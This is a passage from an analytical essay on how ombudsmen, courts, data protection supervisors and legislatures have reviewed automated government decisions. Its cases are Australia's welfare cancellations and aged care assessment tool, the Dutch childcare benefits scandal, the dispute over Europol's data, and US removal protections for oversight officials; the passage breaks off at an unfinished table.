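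The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his first report on 6 August 2025. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes income support payments being cancelled without considering the job seeker's circumstances. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* summarises his two main conclusions, that the cancellations were unlawful and that the agencies had failed to keep their processes and computer systems in line with the law.

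Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) puts the total at 964 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports more than 1,000 job seekers. By either count, far fewer people were affected than under Robodebt, but Anderson thought the effect on vulnerable people could have been catastrophic because each of them lost the money they lived on.

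A cancellation can be unlawful even if a proper decision would have had the same result. Suppose an official who properly considered 964 cases would have cancelled payments in 600 of them. Then 364 people lost money they should have kept, while all 964 lost the consideration the law entitled them to. The Ombudsman could establish the number of unlawful cancellations by comparing the statute with the software. To count the wrong outcomes, someone would have to reopen every case and ask about circumstances that nobody recorded at the time.

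The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework, accepted every recommendation. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* mentions a review of whether decisions under the framework follow the law and a separate independent review of its IT system. Both reviews are broader than the Ombudsman's first report, which covered cancellations under one part of one section of the Social Security (Administration) Act but not the suspensions and penalties that the same system imposes.

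He published a second report on 9 December 2025. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the department again accepted the recommendations, but only "as they pertain to the department". DEWR shares responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, which makes the payments and succeeded the Department of Human Services. Because they share responsibility, each agency could assume that the other has updated the software.

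The government also set aside A$44 million, largely to pay for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), campaigners found this inadequate because Anderson had linked the unlawful decisions to stigma against people on welfare. New staff can exercise discretion where the software did not, but if they share that attitude, they may still cancel payments too readily.

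### An aged care assessment that nobody could overrule

In November 2025 the Australian government changed how it decides how much help older people receive at home. An assessor visits the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns the person a funding level and another a priority in the queue. The assessor cannot change either result, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong.

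Earlier versions of the tool were meant to leave room for an assessor's judgment, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who helped design the original framework and now depends on the system, called the final version a betrayal. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended it as fairer, more consistent and quicker.

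Parliament had little opportunity to object to the ban on overrides. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, sat on the committee that examined the new aged care rules. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, said that the rules did not mention overrides. He found the ban on page 37 of a user guide for assessors. Deleting it from the guide would not have restored assessors' authority to substitute their own decision, because the law gave them none.

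In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced that he would investigate complaints about the system. At first his office did not plan to examine the algorithm itself, which critics told HelloCare was like marking wrong answers without checking the formula. The federal human rights and age discrimination commissioners were more hopeful. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats the inquiry as an investigation into how the tool was used.

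In his report of 26 October 2026, Anderson went well beyond complaint handling and found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered the system unreasonably. In remarks quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he argued that the department had not understood the legal framework it created and might still not. He also thought a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness.

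UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises coverage in the Guardian, also reports that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality controls or checked that all assessors had the necessary clinical qualifications. The department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts in December 2024, according to the national audit office's web page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

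Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The ANAO describes it as a rules-based algorithm, so the main obstacle to understanding it was secrecy. On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department published some information about how the tool classifies people. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment.

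He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to have them reviewed and publish the underlying rules. The other was to assign a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

### Nobody knows how often the tool is wrong

The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate its error rate. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them, but not necessarily that the algorithm turns the answers into the right level of care.

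Reviews of individual decisions give only a rough idea of the error rate. The Aged Care Guide reported these outcomes in mid-2026:

| Outcome of request for review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they considered, or 59 per cent. This share is probably far above the tool's overall error rate, because people with strong grounds for complaint are more likely to ask for a review. If the tool had made 100,000 assessments by then, 132 corrections would be about 0.1 per cent, which is probably far below the error rate. Some families told HelloCare they did not ask for a review because they feared a lower classification, and a review could take 90 days. The true error rate could be almost anywhere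 between the two figures.

A better estimate would require qualified clinicians to reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result. Because clinicians also disagree with one another, two of them would have to assess each person independently. Suppose they assigned different funding levels to 12 per cent of the sample. If the tool differed from a typical clinician in 15 per cent of cases, it would agree with clinicians nearly as often as they agreed with each other. If it differed in 35 per cent of cases, and usually assigned less funding, critics would have strong evidence that it was underassessing people.

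The Ombudsman recommended an independent clinical evaluation, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. His office deals with administration and may not have had the clinicians to do one itself. Leaving the results untested did less damage than the omission in 2017, when the Ombudsman vouched for Robodebt without settling whether its method was lawful. In 2026 Anderson made clear that he had not tested the results, so the department could not claim that he had approved them.

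### The case for an override and the case against

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that a person could replace the tool's decision if it was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, neither agreeing to it nor refusing it, and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

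An override leaves the decision with someone who has assessed the person, whereas escalation requires the assessor to persuade the department that runs the tool while the person waits for an answer. A lengthy review is of little use to someone whose condition is getting worse every month. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

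The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. This is a serious argument, particularly if overrides only ever raise a person's funding. Suppose assessors overrode 10 per cent of 100,000 classifications, adding A$5,000 a year to each person's funding. That would cost A$50 million a year, enough to fund 2,500 people at A$20,000 each. If the budget were fixed, people in the queue would wait longer as a result. Some assessors would also be more generous than others, and the government introduced the tool partly to remove such differences.

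But the budget may not be limiting care at present. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance member of parliament, complained that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year, while the industry said it could serve another 30,000 people. Rae replied that providers had been slow to expand, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If Rae is right, more generous assessments would not immediately produce more care, but they could still change who gets it first.

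### A Senate majority without a law

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman had finished investigating, the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition opposition and the independent senator David Pocock to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The industry group Ageing Australia had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

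The governing Labor party voted against the bill in the Senate and can block it in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority. There is no sign that the House had passed the bill by late November, when a Senate committee again called for an immediate change in the law. This was one of 19 recommendations in the committee's interim report on home care, which also criticised the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) likewise lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and rising prices, among the problems that are often speeding up older people's decline.

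This is close to the case in the spatial model where the two chambers disagree and a recommendation changes nothing. The Senate wants to change the policy, and the lower house prefers to keep it as it is.

However, the model is too pessimistic about what a divided parliament can achieve, because the government made concessions. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised a new form of intervention as the bill was about to pass the Senate. In August the health minister, Mark Butler, was asked whether automated assessments in the national disability scheme would repeat the mistakes, and he cited the planned route for people with particularly complex needs (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler doorstop, Canberra*, 2026).

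The government gave details of the new route on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report. It expects the route to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. It also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027. Anderson doubted that letting assessors refer decisions to the department would be enough. Still, the timing suggests that ministers were responding to the Senate and the approaching report.

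HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that by late November the department was also reviewing the priority mechanism. But people now waiting for an override are relying on the government to decide, after its own review, to provide one.

### Did the Ombudsman become bolder?

| | Robodebt, 2017 | Revenue NSW, 2024 | Compliance framework, 2025 | Aged care tool, 2026 |
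|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | Letters, service and the debt process | Whether software could lawfully issue orders | Cancellations under one provision | Law, transparency, complaints and oversight |
| Left out | An independent answer on legality | How many orders an official would have refused | The wider system of suspensions and penalties | Clinical accuracy |
| Finding | Consistent with law and policy | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unreasonable |
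| Agency's response | Accepted proposals to improve the service | Changed its process in stages | Accepted all recommendations | "Noted" the main recommendation |
| Result | Averaging continued until 2019 | The Solicitor General's advice settled the law | New reviews and A$44 million | A limited review route and an independent review |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's language and conclusions were much tougher in 2025 and 2026 than in 2017. The change extended beyond software. According to SBS, the Ombudsman found in a 2025 investigation that Services Australia was making financial abuse worse by failing to enforce child support payments. The Ombudsman's 2026 report has an accusation as its title, *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies*. These are prominent reports, though, and a fair comparison would also include the investigations that ended without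 publicity in each period.

New powers explain little of the change. The Ombudsman still cannot issue binding orders. The new duty to assist makes it riskier for officials to hide advice, but he reached the central finding on the compliance framework by comparing an act of parliament with what the software did, and he could have done that in 2017.

Clearer law helps to explain the 2025 finding, since parliament had granted a discretion that the software did not exercise. It explains the other cases less well. Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that Robodebt was lawful, but the Ombudsman's office did not press the point. In aged care, the law supported the department's claim that assessors had no power to override the tool, and Anderson criticised the law itself.

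The remaining explanations are leadership and the aftermath of Robodebt, which are difficult to separate because Anderson took office in August 2022, the same month the government established the royal commission. The commission showed publicly how officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, which would make another mistaken approval more embarrassing. Public attention alone cannot be the explanation, because Robodebt was already a major news story during the 2017 investigation.

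The decision rule from the earlier illustration shows why that could matter. It assumed that an ombudsman loses nothing by staying silent, and she challenged the agency only if the chance of compliance was above 0.5. Suppose silence now costs her 4 if the system turns out to be faulty, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. Staying silent is then worth −3.2 to her on average, and she should challenge the agency if

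14c − 7 > −3.2

The threshold falls to about 0.27. An ombudsman with the same powers and temperament would challenge more agencies, and agencies would defy her more often.

The New South Wales case gives some reason to doubt that everything depended on Anderson. A different ombudsman there sought barristers' advice on automation and published it in 2021, before the royal commission was set up. By then Robodebt had failed in court, so he, like Anderson, could see what happened when an oversight body left a legal doubt unresolved.

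Anderson also had less to fear in 2026 than the tone of his report suggests. The Senate had voted for an override nearly four months earlier, and the opposition, the Greens and other oversight bodies were already criticising the tool. This political support made it easier for him to speak but did not secure the main change he wanted. The government had been more willing to accept his findings on the compliance framework, which its opponents had created when in office. This fits Schroeder's argument that reviewers do better when the government that chose a policy has left office. But correcting about 1,000 cancellations was also a much smaller concession than giving up control over funding levels in a programme with more than 390,000 people, and this may explain the difference as much as who designed the system.

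## Dutch childcare benefits and Europol's data: how legislatures responded

The Australian Senate could not restore assessors' power to overrule the aged care tool while the lower house disagreed. But a united legislature can help people whom reviewing bodies have failed. The Dutch parliament eventually did this for families whose childcare benefits the tax office had reclaimed with the approval of the country's highest administrative judges. A united legislature can also override a reviewing body's decision. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered the police agency Europol to sort or delete large stores of personal data. Less than six months later the European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, changed the law so that Europol could continue using some of the data.

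### A €400 gap and a €9,600 debt

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax office pays it in advance, based on an estimate, and works out the final amount after the year ends. The law ties the benefit to childcare costs the parent has paid. For years the tax office took this to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing.

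In an invented example, a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 80 per cent. She receives €9,600 and must pay the other €2,400 herself. She can prove only €11,600 in payments because she paid one €400 bill in cash and lost the receipt.

| Reading of the law | Benefit she may keep | Amount she must repay |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €9,600 |
| In proportion to proven costs | €9,280 | €320 |

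She has already paid the benefit to the childminder, so she has to get the €9,600 from somewhere else. If the tax office finds the same gap three years in a row, she owes €28,800.

The law on income-related benefits also required parents to repay the reclaimed amount in full, and it had no hardship clause. The tax office concluded that it could not reduce a debt even if the parent had made a small, honest mistake.

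### How the tax office chose whom to check

The repayment rule was simple arithmetic. In 2013, the tax office introduced a separate model, based on machine learning, that gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The model was separate from SyRI, which a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

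Other families came under suspicion because of their childminder. In 2013, after news reports that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, the tax office set up a team to look for businesses that helped people cheat. If the team suspected a childminding agency, the tax office could stop the benefits of every parent who used it, however the model had rated them.

The model affected which families were checked, and the repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost them. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 families with Dutch nationality and 100 of 1,000 families without it have the €400 gap. The tax office checks 5 per cent of the Dutch families and 30 per cent of the others, and its checks are no better than chance at finding families with a gap. It therefore finds 5 gaps among the Dutch families and 30 among the others.

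| | Debts of Dutch families | Debts of other families |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €48,000 | €288,000 |
| In proportion to proven costs | €1,600 | €9,600 |

Changing the repayment rule cuts the debts by about 97 per cent, but families without Dutch nationality still owe six times as much as the others. Removing the model would end that difference, but anyone the tax office checked would still face a ruinous debt. Repairing the system therefore required examining both the rule and the model, which different reviewing bodies did at different times.

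### The judges who upheld the rule

The Council of State advises the Dutch government on bills, and one of its divisions is the highest court for disputes over benefits. From the early 2010s, this court repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing reading. Most lower courts followed it, as they acknowledged in their own 2021 review.

The judges deferred to the tax office on what parents had to repay. These cases did not concern the accuracy of the risk model or its treatment of foreign nationals, so they are not evidence that the judges trusted an algorithm.

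On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation, holding that parents were entitled to benefits in proportion to the costs they could prove, and that the tax office could reduce a debt if full recovery would be disproportionate. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the law had probably allowed this reading all along. A parliamentary committee also concluded in 2020 that the statute had not compelled such harsh treatment.

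The political situation had changed more than the law. In June 2019 Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, admitted that the tax office had wronged one group of parents. He then appointed an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former vice-president of the Council of State. By October, a court that ruled for parents could expect support from politicians who had previously demanded toughness. The timing fits the theory that courts wait for political support before ruling against the government, but it fits equally well with judges learning from news reports what their rulings had done to people.

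The court examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases"), published in November 2021. The judges concluded that they had kept to the strict line for too long and could have abandoned it sooner. They had believed that the statute gave them no choice, and they had wanted their case law to be consistent. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the division, apologised to the parents.

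Consistency is a plausible explanation, although judges' accounts of their own motives are not independent evidence, and a court that had feared parliament would have found that hard to admit. A court that has told hundreds of parents that the law leaves no discretion cannot later find any without admitting it was wrong about all of them. Gersen and Stephenson call this problem persistence.

In February 2022, in a case about a mayor's order to close a home in the town of Harderwijk, the court announced a stricter test that applies well beyond benefits. It had previously asked only whether the authority could reasonably have reached the decision, much like the English test that Danielle Johnson met. It would now look more closely at whether a decision was suitable and necessary, and whether its harm was out of proportion to its purpose.

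### The ombudsman and the data protection authority

The National Ombudsman had warned about the tax office's conduct more than two years before the judges changed course. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), his report of August 2017, covered 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The tax office had stopped their benefits before establishing that they had done anything wrong, then taken far too long to deal with their objections. He recommended compensation.

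Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, had reached a similar conclusion five months earlier, in March 2017, and advised her superiors that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020. The families began to receive compensation after Donner's committee reported in November 2019 that the tax office had been biased against them as a group.

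The Dutch ombudsman published a severe and well-founded criticism in August 2017, four months after his Australian counterpart had accepted Robodebt. Robodebt's income averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule both remained in use until late 2019. For more than two years, the Dutch ombudsman's sound criticism did little more for parents than the Australian ombudsman's mistaken acceptance did for claimants. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch report concerned the treatment of one group and did not try to overturn the repayment rule for everyone. The report did leave a public record that journalists and members of parliament could use.

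The Dutch data protection authority examined the risk model and found in July 2020 that the tax office had handled nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The office had kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. It had also used nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. In December 2021 the authority fined the office €2.75 million.

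A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 over a list of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of whom had no connection with childcare benefit.

The fines mattered mainly because of the findings behind them. The tax office had ended these practices before the fines, and fining a ministry only moves public money from one part of the state to another. But a parent who had suspected that her nationality counted against her now had an official body's conclusion that the tax office had used it unlawfully, which no repayment case would have given her.

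### From parliamentary inquiry to compensation

Parliament passed the benefits law without a hardship clause in 2005, and in 2013 many members called for tougher action against fraud. Two members, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later spent years pressing ministers for documents, while reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws found affected families and published what had happened to them. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the fire alarm had been ringing since 2017, but the rest of parliament responded only when outsiders and a handful of legislators pushed it to.

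In late 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee blamed the tax office and ministers. It also blamed parliament for writing a law that could not take account of individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for helping to keep the harsh practice going. The government resigned in January 2021.

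Parliament had already begun to repair the law in 2020, when it added a hardship clause to the benefits law and provided for compensation to parents who had suffered under the all-or-nothing rule in earlier years. At the end of that year the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and a 2022 act wrote this into law, along with debt relief and payments to children. The 2019 rulings had changed what the tax office could demand from future claimants, but no court could have set up a payment scheme for tens of thousands of families who had never sued.

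A second, fuller parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The inquiry covered fraud policy from the 1990s onwards. It found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that this could happen again.

Voters did not clearly punish the government. In the March 2021 election, two months after the resignation, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and gained a seat. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of how voters saw the affair. Still, it suggests that the pressure for repair came more from parliament, the press and the courts than from fear of losing the next election, which is the threat that Stephenson's and Vanberg's models depend on.

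### What the supervisor ordered Europol to do

The Europol dispute was about storing and analysing data in bulk, not about a decision on an individual or a system that makes such decisions. The case belongs here because it involves a technical agency, a reviewing body with binding powers and a legislature that intervened.

National police forces send Europol data to analyse. Under the law at the time, Europol could process personal data only about people in certain categories, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants, as JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals* (2022) explains. It therefore had to work out each person's category. Riehle's *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (2022) reports that the datasets in dispute had not gone through this step, notably because they were so large.

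The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opened an inquiry on his own initiative in 2019. According to EDPS (2022), the supervisor formally admonished Europol in September 2020 for continuing to store this data. Europol took some measures but did not do what the supervisor had asked. On 3 January 2022 he ordered it to categorise the data and delete any it had not categorised in time. ABC Color's *Tribunal de Justicia de la UE rechaza recurso contra la reforma* (2026) gives the deadlines as six months for newly received data and twelve months for data already stored.

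A hypothetical example shows why the deadlines mattered. Suppose a police force sends Europol the contents of a messaging service with 300,000 users, and analysts can categorise 500 people per working day. In six months, or about 125 working days, they can categorise 62,500 people and must delete the data on the other 237,500. Most of those people probably have nothing to do with any crime, but a few may be suspects nobody has yet identified. Europol would need 600 working days, or well over two years, to categorise everyone.

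Europol objected that the order would impair its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). The supervisor argued that the law did not let Europol keep the data on those terms. He did not claim that the data were useless to investigators, but their usefulness was an argument for changing the law.

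### The law changes before the deadline

The legislators did change the Europol Regulation. The Commission had proposed a revision in December 2020, after the admonishment but a year before the order. While the European Parliament and the Council were negotiating, the Council's French presidency prepared a legal solution for the data already stored, which member states considered crucial for fighting crime, as Agence Europe reported. The Greens in the Parliament voted against the reform.

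The amended regulation took effect in late June 2022, about six months before Europol's deadline for the stored data. Two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, let Europol, under certain conditions, keep processing data it had already received in support of criminal investigations. For new data, the regulation gave Europol 18 months to sort people into categories, or up to three years in justified cases.

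In the invented example, 18 months would be enough to categorise about 187,500 of the 300,000 people. With three years, the analysts could finish.

The legislators changed the law on which the order rested, which made the order largely irrelevant to the data that met the new conditions. They did not cancel the order itself, although Agence Europe described it as annulled. Legislators who can rewrite the rule behind a finding can let the practice continue without disputing the finding.

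Such an override can be legitimate. If Stone and Mittelstadt are right that power over people needs democratic authorisation, elected legislators are better placed than an appointed supervisor to decide how long the police may keep data. The amendment also put conditions and time limits on a practice that previously had no legal basis. The supervisor's narrower objection was that legislators had retroactively legalised breaches and undermined an independent authority's decision in a particular case.

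### A supervisor without a right to sue

In September 2022 the supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the two transitional articles. Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge EU legislation without showing that it affects them, but nearly everyone else must show that an act concerns them directly and individually.

The General Court dismissed the supervisor's action as inadmissible on 6 September 2023 because the articles did not directly affect his legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023). According to eucrim's *General Court*, the court reasoned that the amendment did not change the supervisor's tasks or powers, and that his order was an administrative decision that could not limit what legislators did. It also found that the new articles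 left Europol some discretion over the data, so their effect was not automatic.

The supervisor appealed, and in May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the Court of Justice, took his side. Riehle (2025) reports in *AG* that the adviser thought the courts should not read the conditions for suing so strictly that they hindered a body responsible for enforcing data protection. He also thought the supervisor had shown convincingly how the articles could affect his legal status.

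The Court of Justice disagreed and dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026, which ended the case. Europa Press' *El supervisor europeo de protección de datos pierde recurso contra las reglas* reports that the court considered the supervisor an independent authority but not an "institution" in the sense of the EU treaties, so he had to prove a direct interest like any other body. The court found that the articles did not affect his functions or rights. ABC Color adds that he also could not rely on the principle of institutional balance, which protects each EU institution's powers from the others.

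The Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights, as Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a post for a Swedish digital rights foundation. The headline's claim that the judgment makes the supervisor meaningless goes too far, because the supervisor can still investigate Europol and issue orders under the new rules. But the criticism identifies a real gap. The Court examined whether the supervisor still had his powers, while his complaint was that legislators had made ineffective a decision he had already taken using those powers.

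Someone whose data Europol holds could still challenge the articles indirectly, for instance in a dispute over a request to delete the data. But that person would first have to discover that Europol had the data, and most people in the datasets do not know that they are in them. The supervisor knew about the datasets but could not get a ruling on the law.

### How well the override model fits

Europol fits the case in the spatial model where both chambers want the agency's policy. The supervisor moved the policy towards deletion, and the two chambers reversed most of that change. His binding powers gave him no more lasting influence than a recommendation might have.

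The model does not explain why he issued the order. He had seen the Commission's proposal and could guess what national governments wanted. He may have underestimated the speed of the response, or he may have thought that the law required him to act. He may also have seen some benefit in forcing legislators to authorise the practice openly and with conditions, rather than letting Europol continue it quietly. Epstein and Knight's objection to models that assume perfect foresight applies here.

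In the Netherlands, the threat of a legislative override described in the model may have influenced the judges even though parliament never carried it out. Parliament did not have to override them during the 2010s because they were already giving the tax office what most politicians seemed to want. If the court had adopted its milder reading in 2013, during the outcry over Bulgarian fraud, parliament might well have passed a law to reverse it. By late 2019 most politicians wanted to help the families, and parliament built on the court's rulings. There were no overrides in either period, so counting them would not reveal this difference.

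| | Dutch childcare benefits | Europol's data |
|---|---|---|
| First formal criticism | Ombudsman's recommendation, August 2017 | Supervisor's admonishment, September 2020 |
| Legislature's position at that time | Mostly in favour of strict enforcement | Under pressure from governments to give Europol more room |
| Who could see the harm | Families with debts, then the press | Almost none of the people in the datasets |
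| Legislature's response | Hardship clause and compensation from 2020 | Amendment in June 2022 |
| Later court ruling on the response | None needed | Supervisor had no right to sue |

The visibility of the harm probably mattered a great deal. Newspapers could tell the story of a parent who had lost her savings over a missing receipt, but people who did not know that Europol was storing their messages could not come forward. It was also easier to imagine that an investigation might fail without the deleted data than to imagine the harm of keeping it. Complaints offer little help in such cases. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 133 admissible complaints in 2025, most of them from EU staff and most about the Commission. An inquiry that the supervisor opened on his own initiative brought the Europol problem to light.

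But these two cases cannot show that visibility decides how legislatures respond, because they differ in other ways, any of which could account for the result. Legislators may be more willing to give money to parents than to take data from the police. One reviewer could only recommend, while the other could give orders. The Dutch sequence also includes a court that reversed its position. Both cases are famous because the legislature did something dramatic. Legislatures may more commonly do nothing after a finding, and neither case shows how often that happens. A better test would compare many findings against the same agency, some about visible harm and some about hidden harm, and record what the legislature did after each.

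### What the reviewing bodies gained and lost

The Dutch judges lost the most reputation but kept all their formal powers. Supporting the tax office damaged their standing far more than ruling against it would have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deference protects political capital. However, deference may have protected them for several years, and the damage came only when the public learned what they had approved.

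The National Ombudsman still cannot issue binding orders, but his warning proved right. Since January 2023, the data protection authority has had the new task of coordinating the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands. The affair was one of the main arguments for creating this role. The government planned to raise its budget from €1 million in the first year to €3.6 million by 2026, a small sum compared with the scale of Dutch government software.

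Parliament and the Council undid much of the effect of one order by the EU's data protection supervisor, and he failed to gain a right to defend it in court. But they also expanded his formal powers by passing the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which made his office responsible for supervising AI systems in EU institutions. Overriding him on Europol therefore did not mean that they wanted a weaker supervisor everywhere. Nothing suggests that they cut his budget in response to the order.

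Other institutions also continued to take the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) seriously. In July 2025 the Commission and Microsoft withdrew their lawsuits against his decision on the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, according to the EDPS. They would have had more reason to continue the lawsuits if a public defeat made every later order easier to defy. One dispute is not enough to show whether defeats have that effect, and the Commission may have had its own reasons for complying.

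Wojciech Wiewiórowski's position does depend on the bodies that overrode him, since Parliament and the Council jointly appoint the supervisor. His five-year term began in December 2019. The EDPS reports that the selection procedure for the next term was still unfinished in 2025, and that he remained in office. The delay does not prove retaliation, but a supervisor is in an uncomfortable position when he is waiting to hear about reappointment while suing both institutions that decide it.

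The dispute over Europol's data reopened when the Commission proposed a regulation on 24 June 2026 to replace the current one. *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), by the civil liberties campaign group Statewatch, says the proposal would give Europol unprecedented access to data on current and potential cross-border investigations. The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul* reports that the supervisor supports a stronger Europol but warns in his opinion on the proposal that the agency could keep data on large numbers of people with no established link to crime for an "extensive and unspecified" period. He has been able to object before the law changes, but if Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal anyway, the November judgment means that he can challenge it in court only if it directly alters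 his own legal position.

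## Designing reviewing bodies for automated decisions

Protection from removal matters more than most design choices, because a body whose members the government can dismiss will find it hard to use any other power. The EU's data protection supervisor kept his post while the two institutions he was suing decided whether to reappoint him. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump dismissed members of a privacy board and 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and their lawsuits show how weak some legal protections are.

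### Protection from removal

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counter-terrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that on 21 January 2025 the White House asked two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they did not. In May a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate both. According to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*, he reasoned that unrestricted power to remove members would make the board beholden to the authority it is supposed to oversee.

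On 1 July, an appeals court suspended the order reinstating board members LeBlanc and Felten, although they argued that without them the board would lack a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) notes that the board's statute does not explicitly limit the removal of members. Courts have sometimes inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyses and advises. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

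The Supreme Court issued that ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. A statute had let the president remove the commission's members only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Court held, six to three, that this limit was unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power and the president must control those who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

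Inspectors general investigate the departments they work in and also report to Congress. During his first term, Trump dismissed several, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. The law already required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal. In 2022, Congress also required detailed reasons specific to each case, according to Law & Crime. In January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 without notice, citing "changing priorities", and eight of them sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*.

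In September Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The statute could delay a dismissal by a month but not prevent it.

| Who lost their post | Protection in the statute | What the courts decided |
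|---|---|---|
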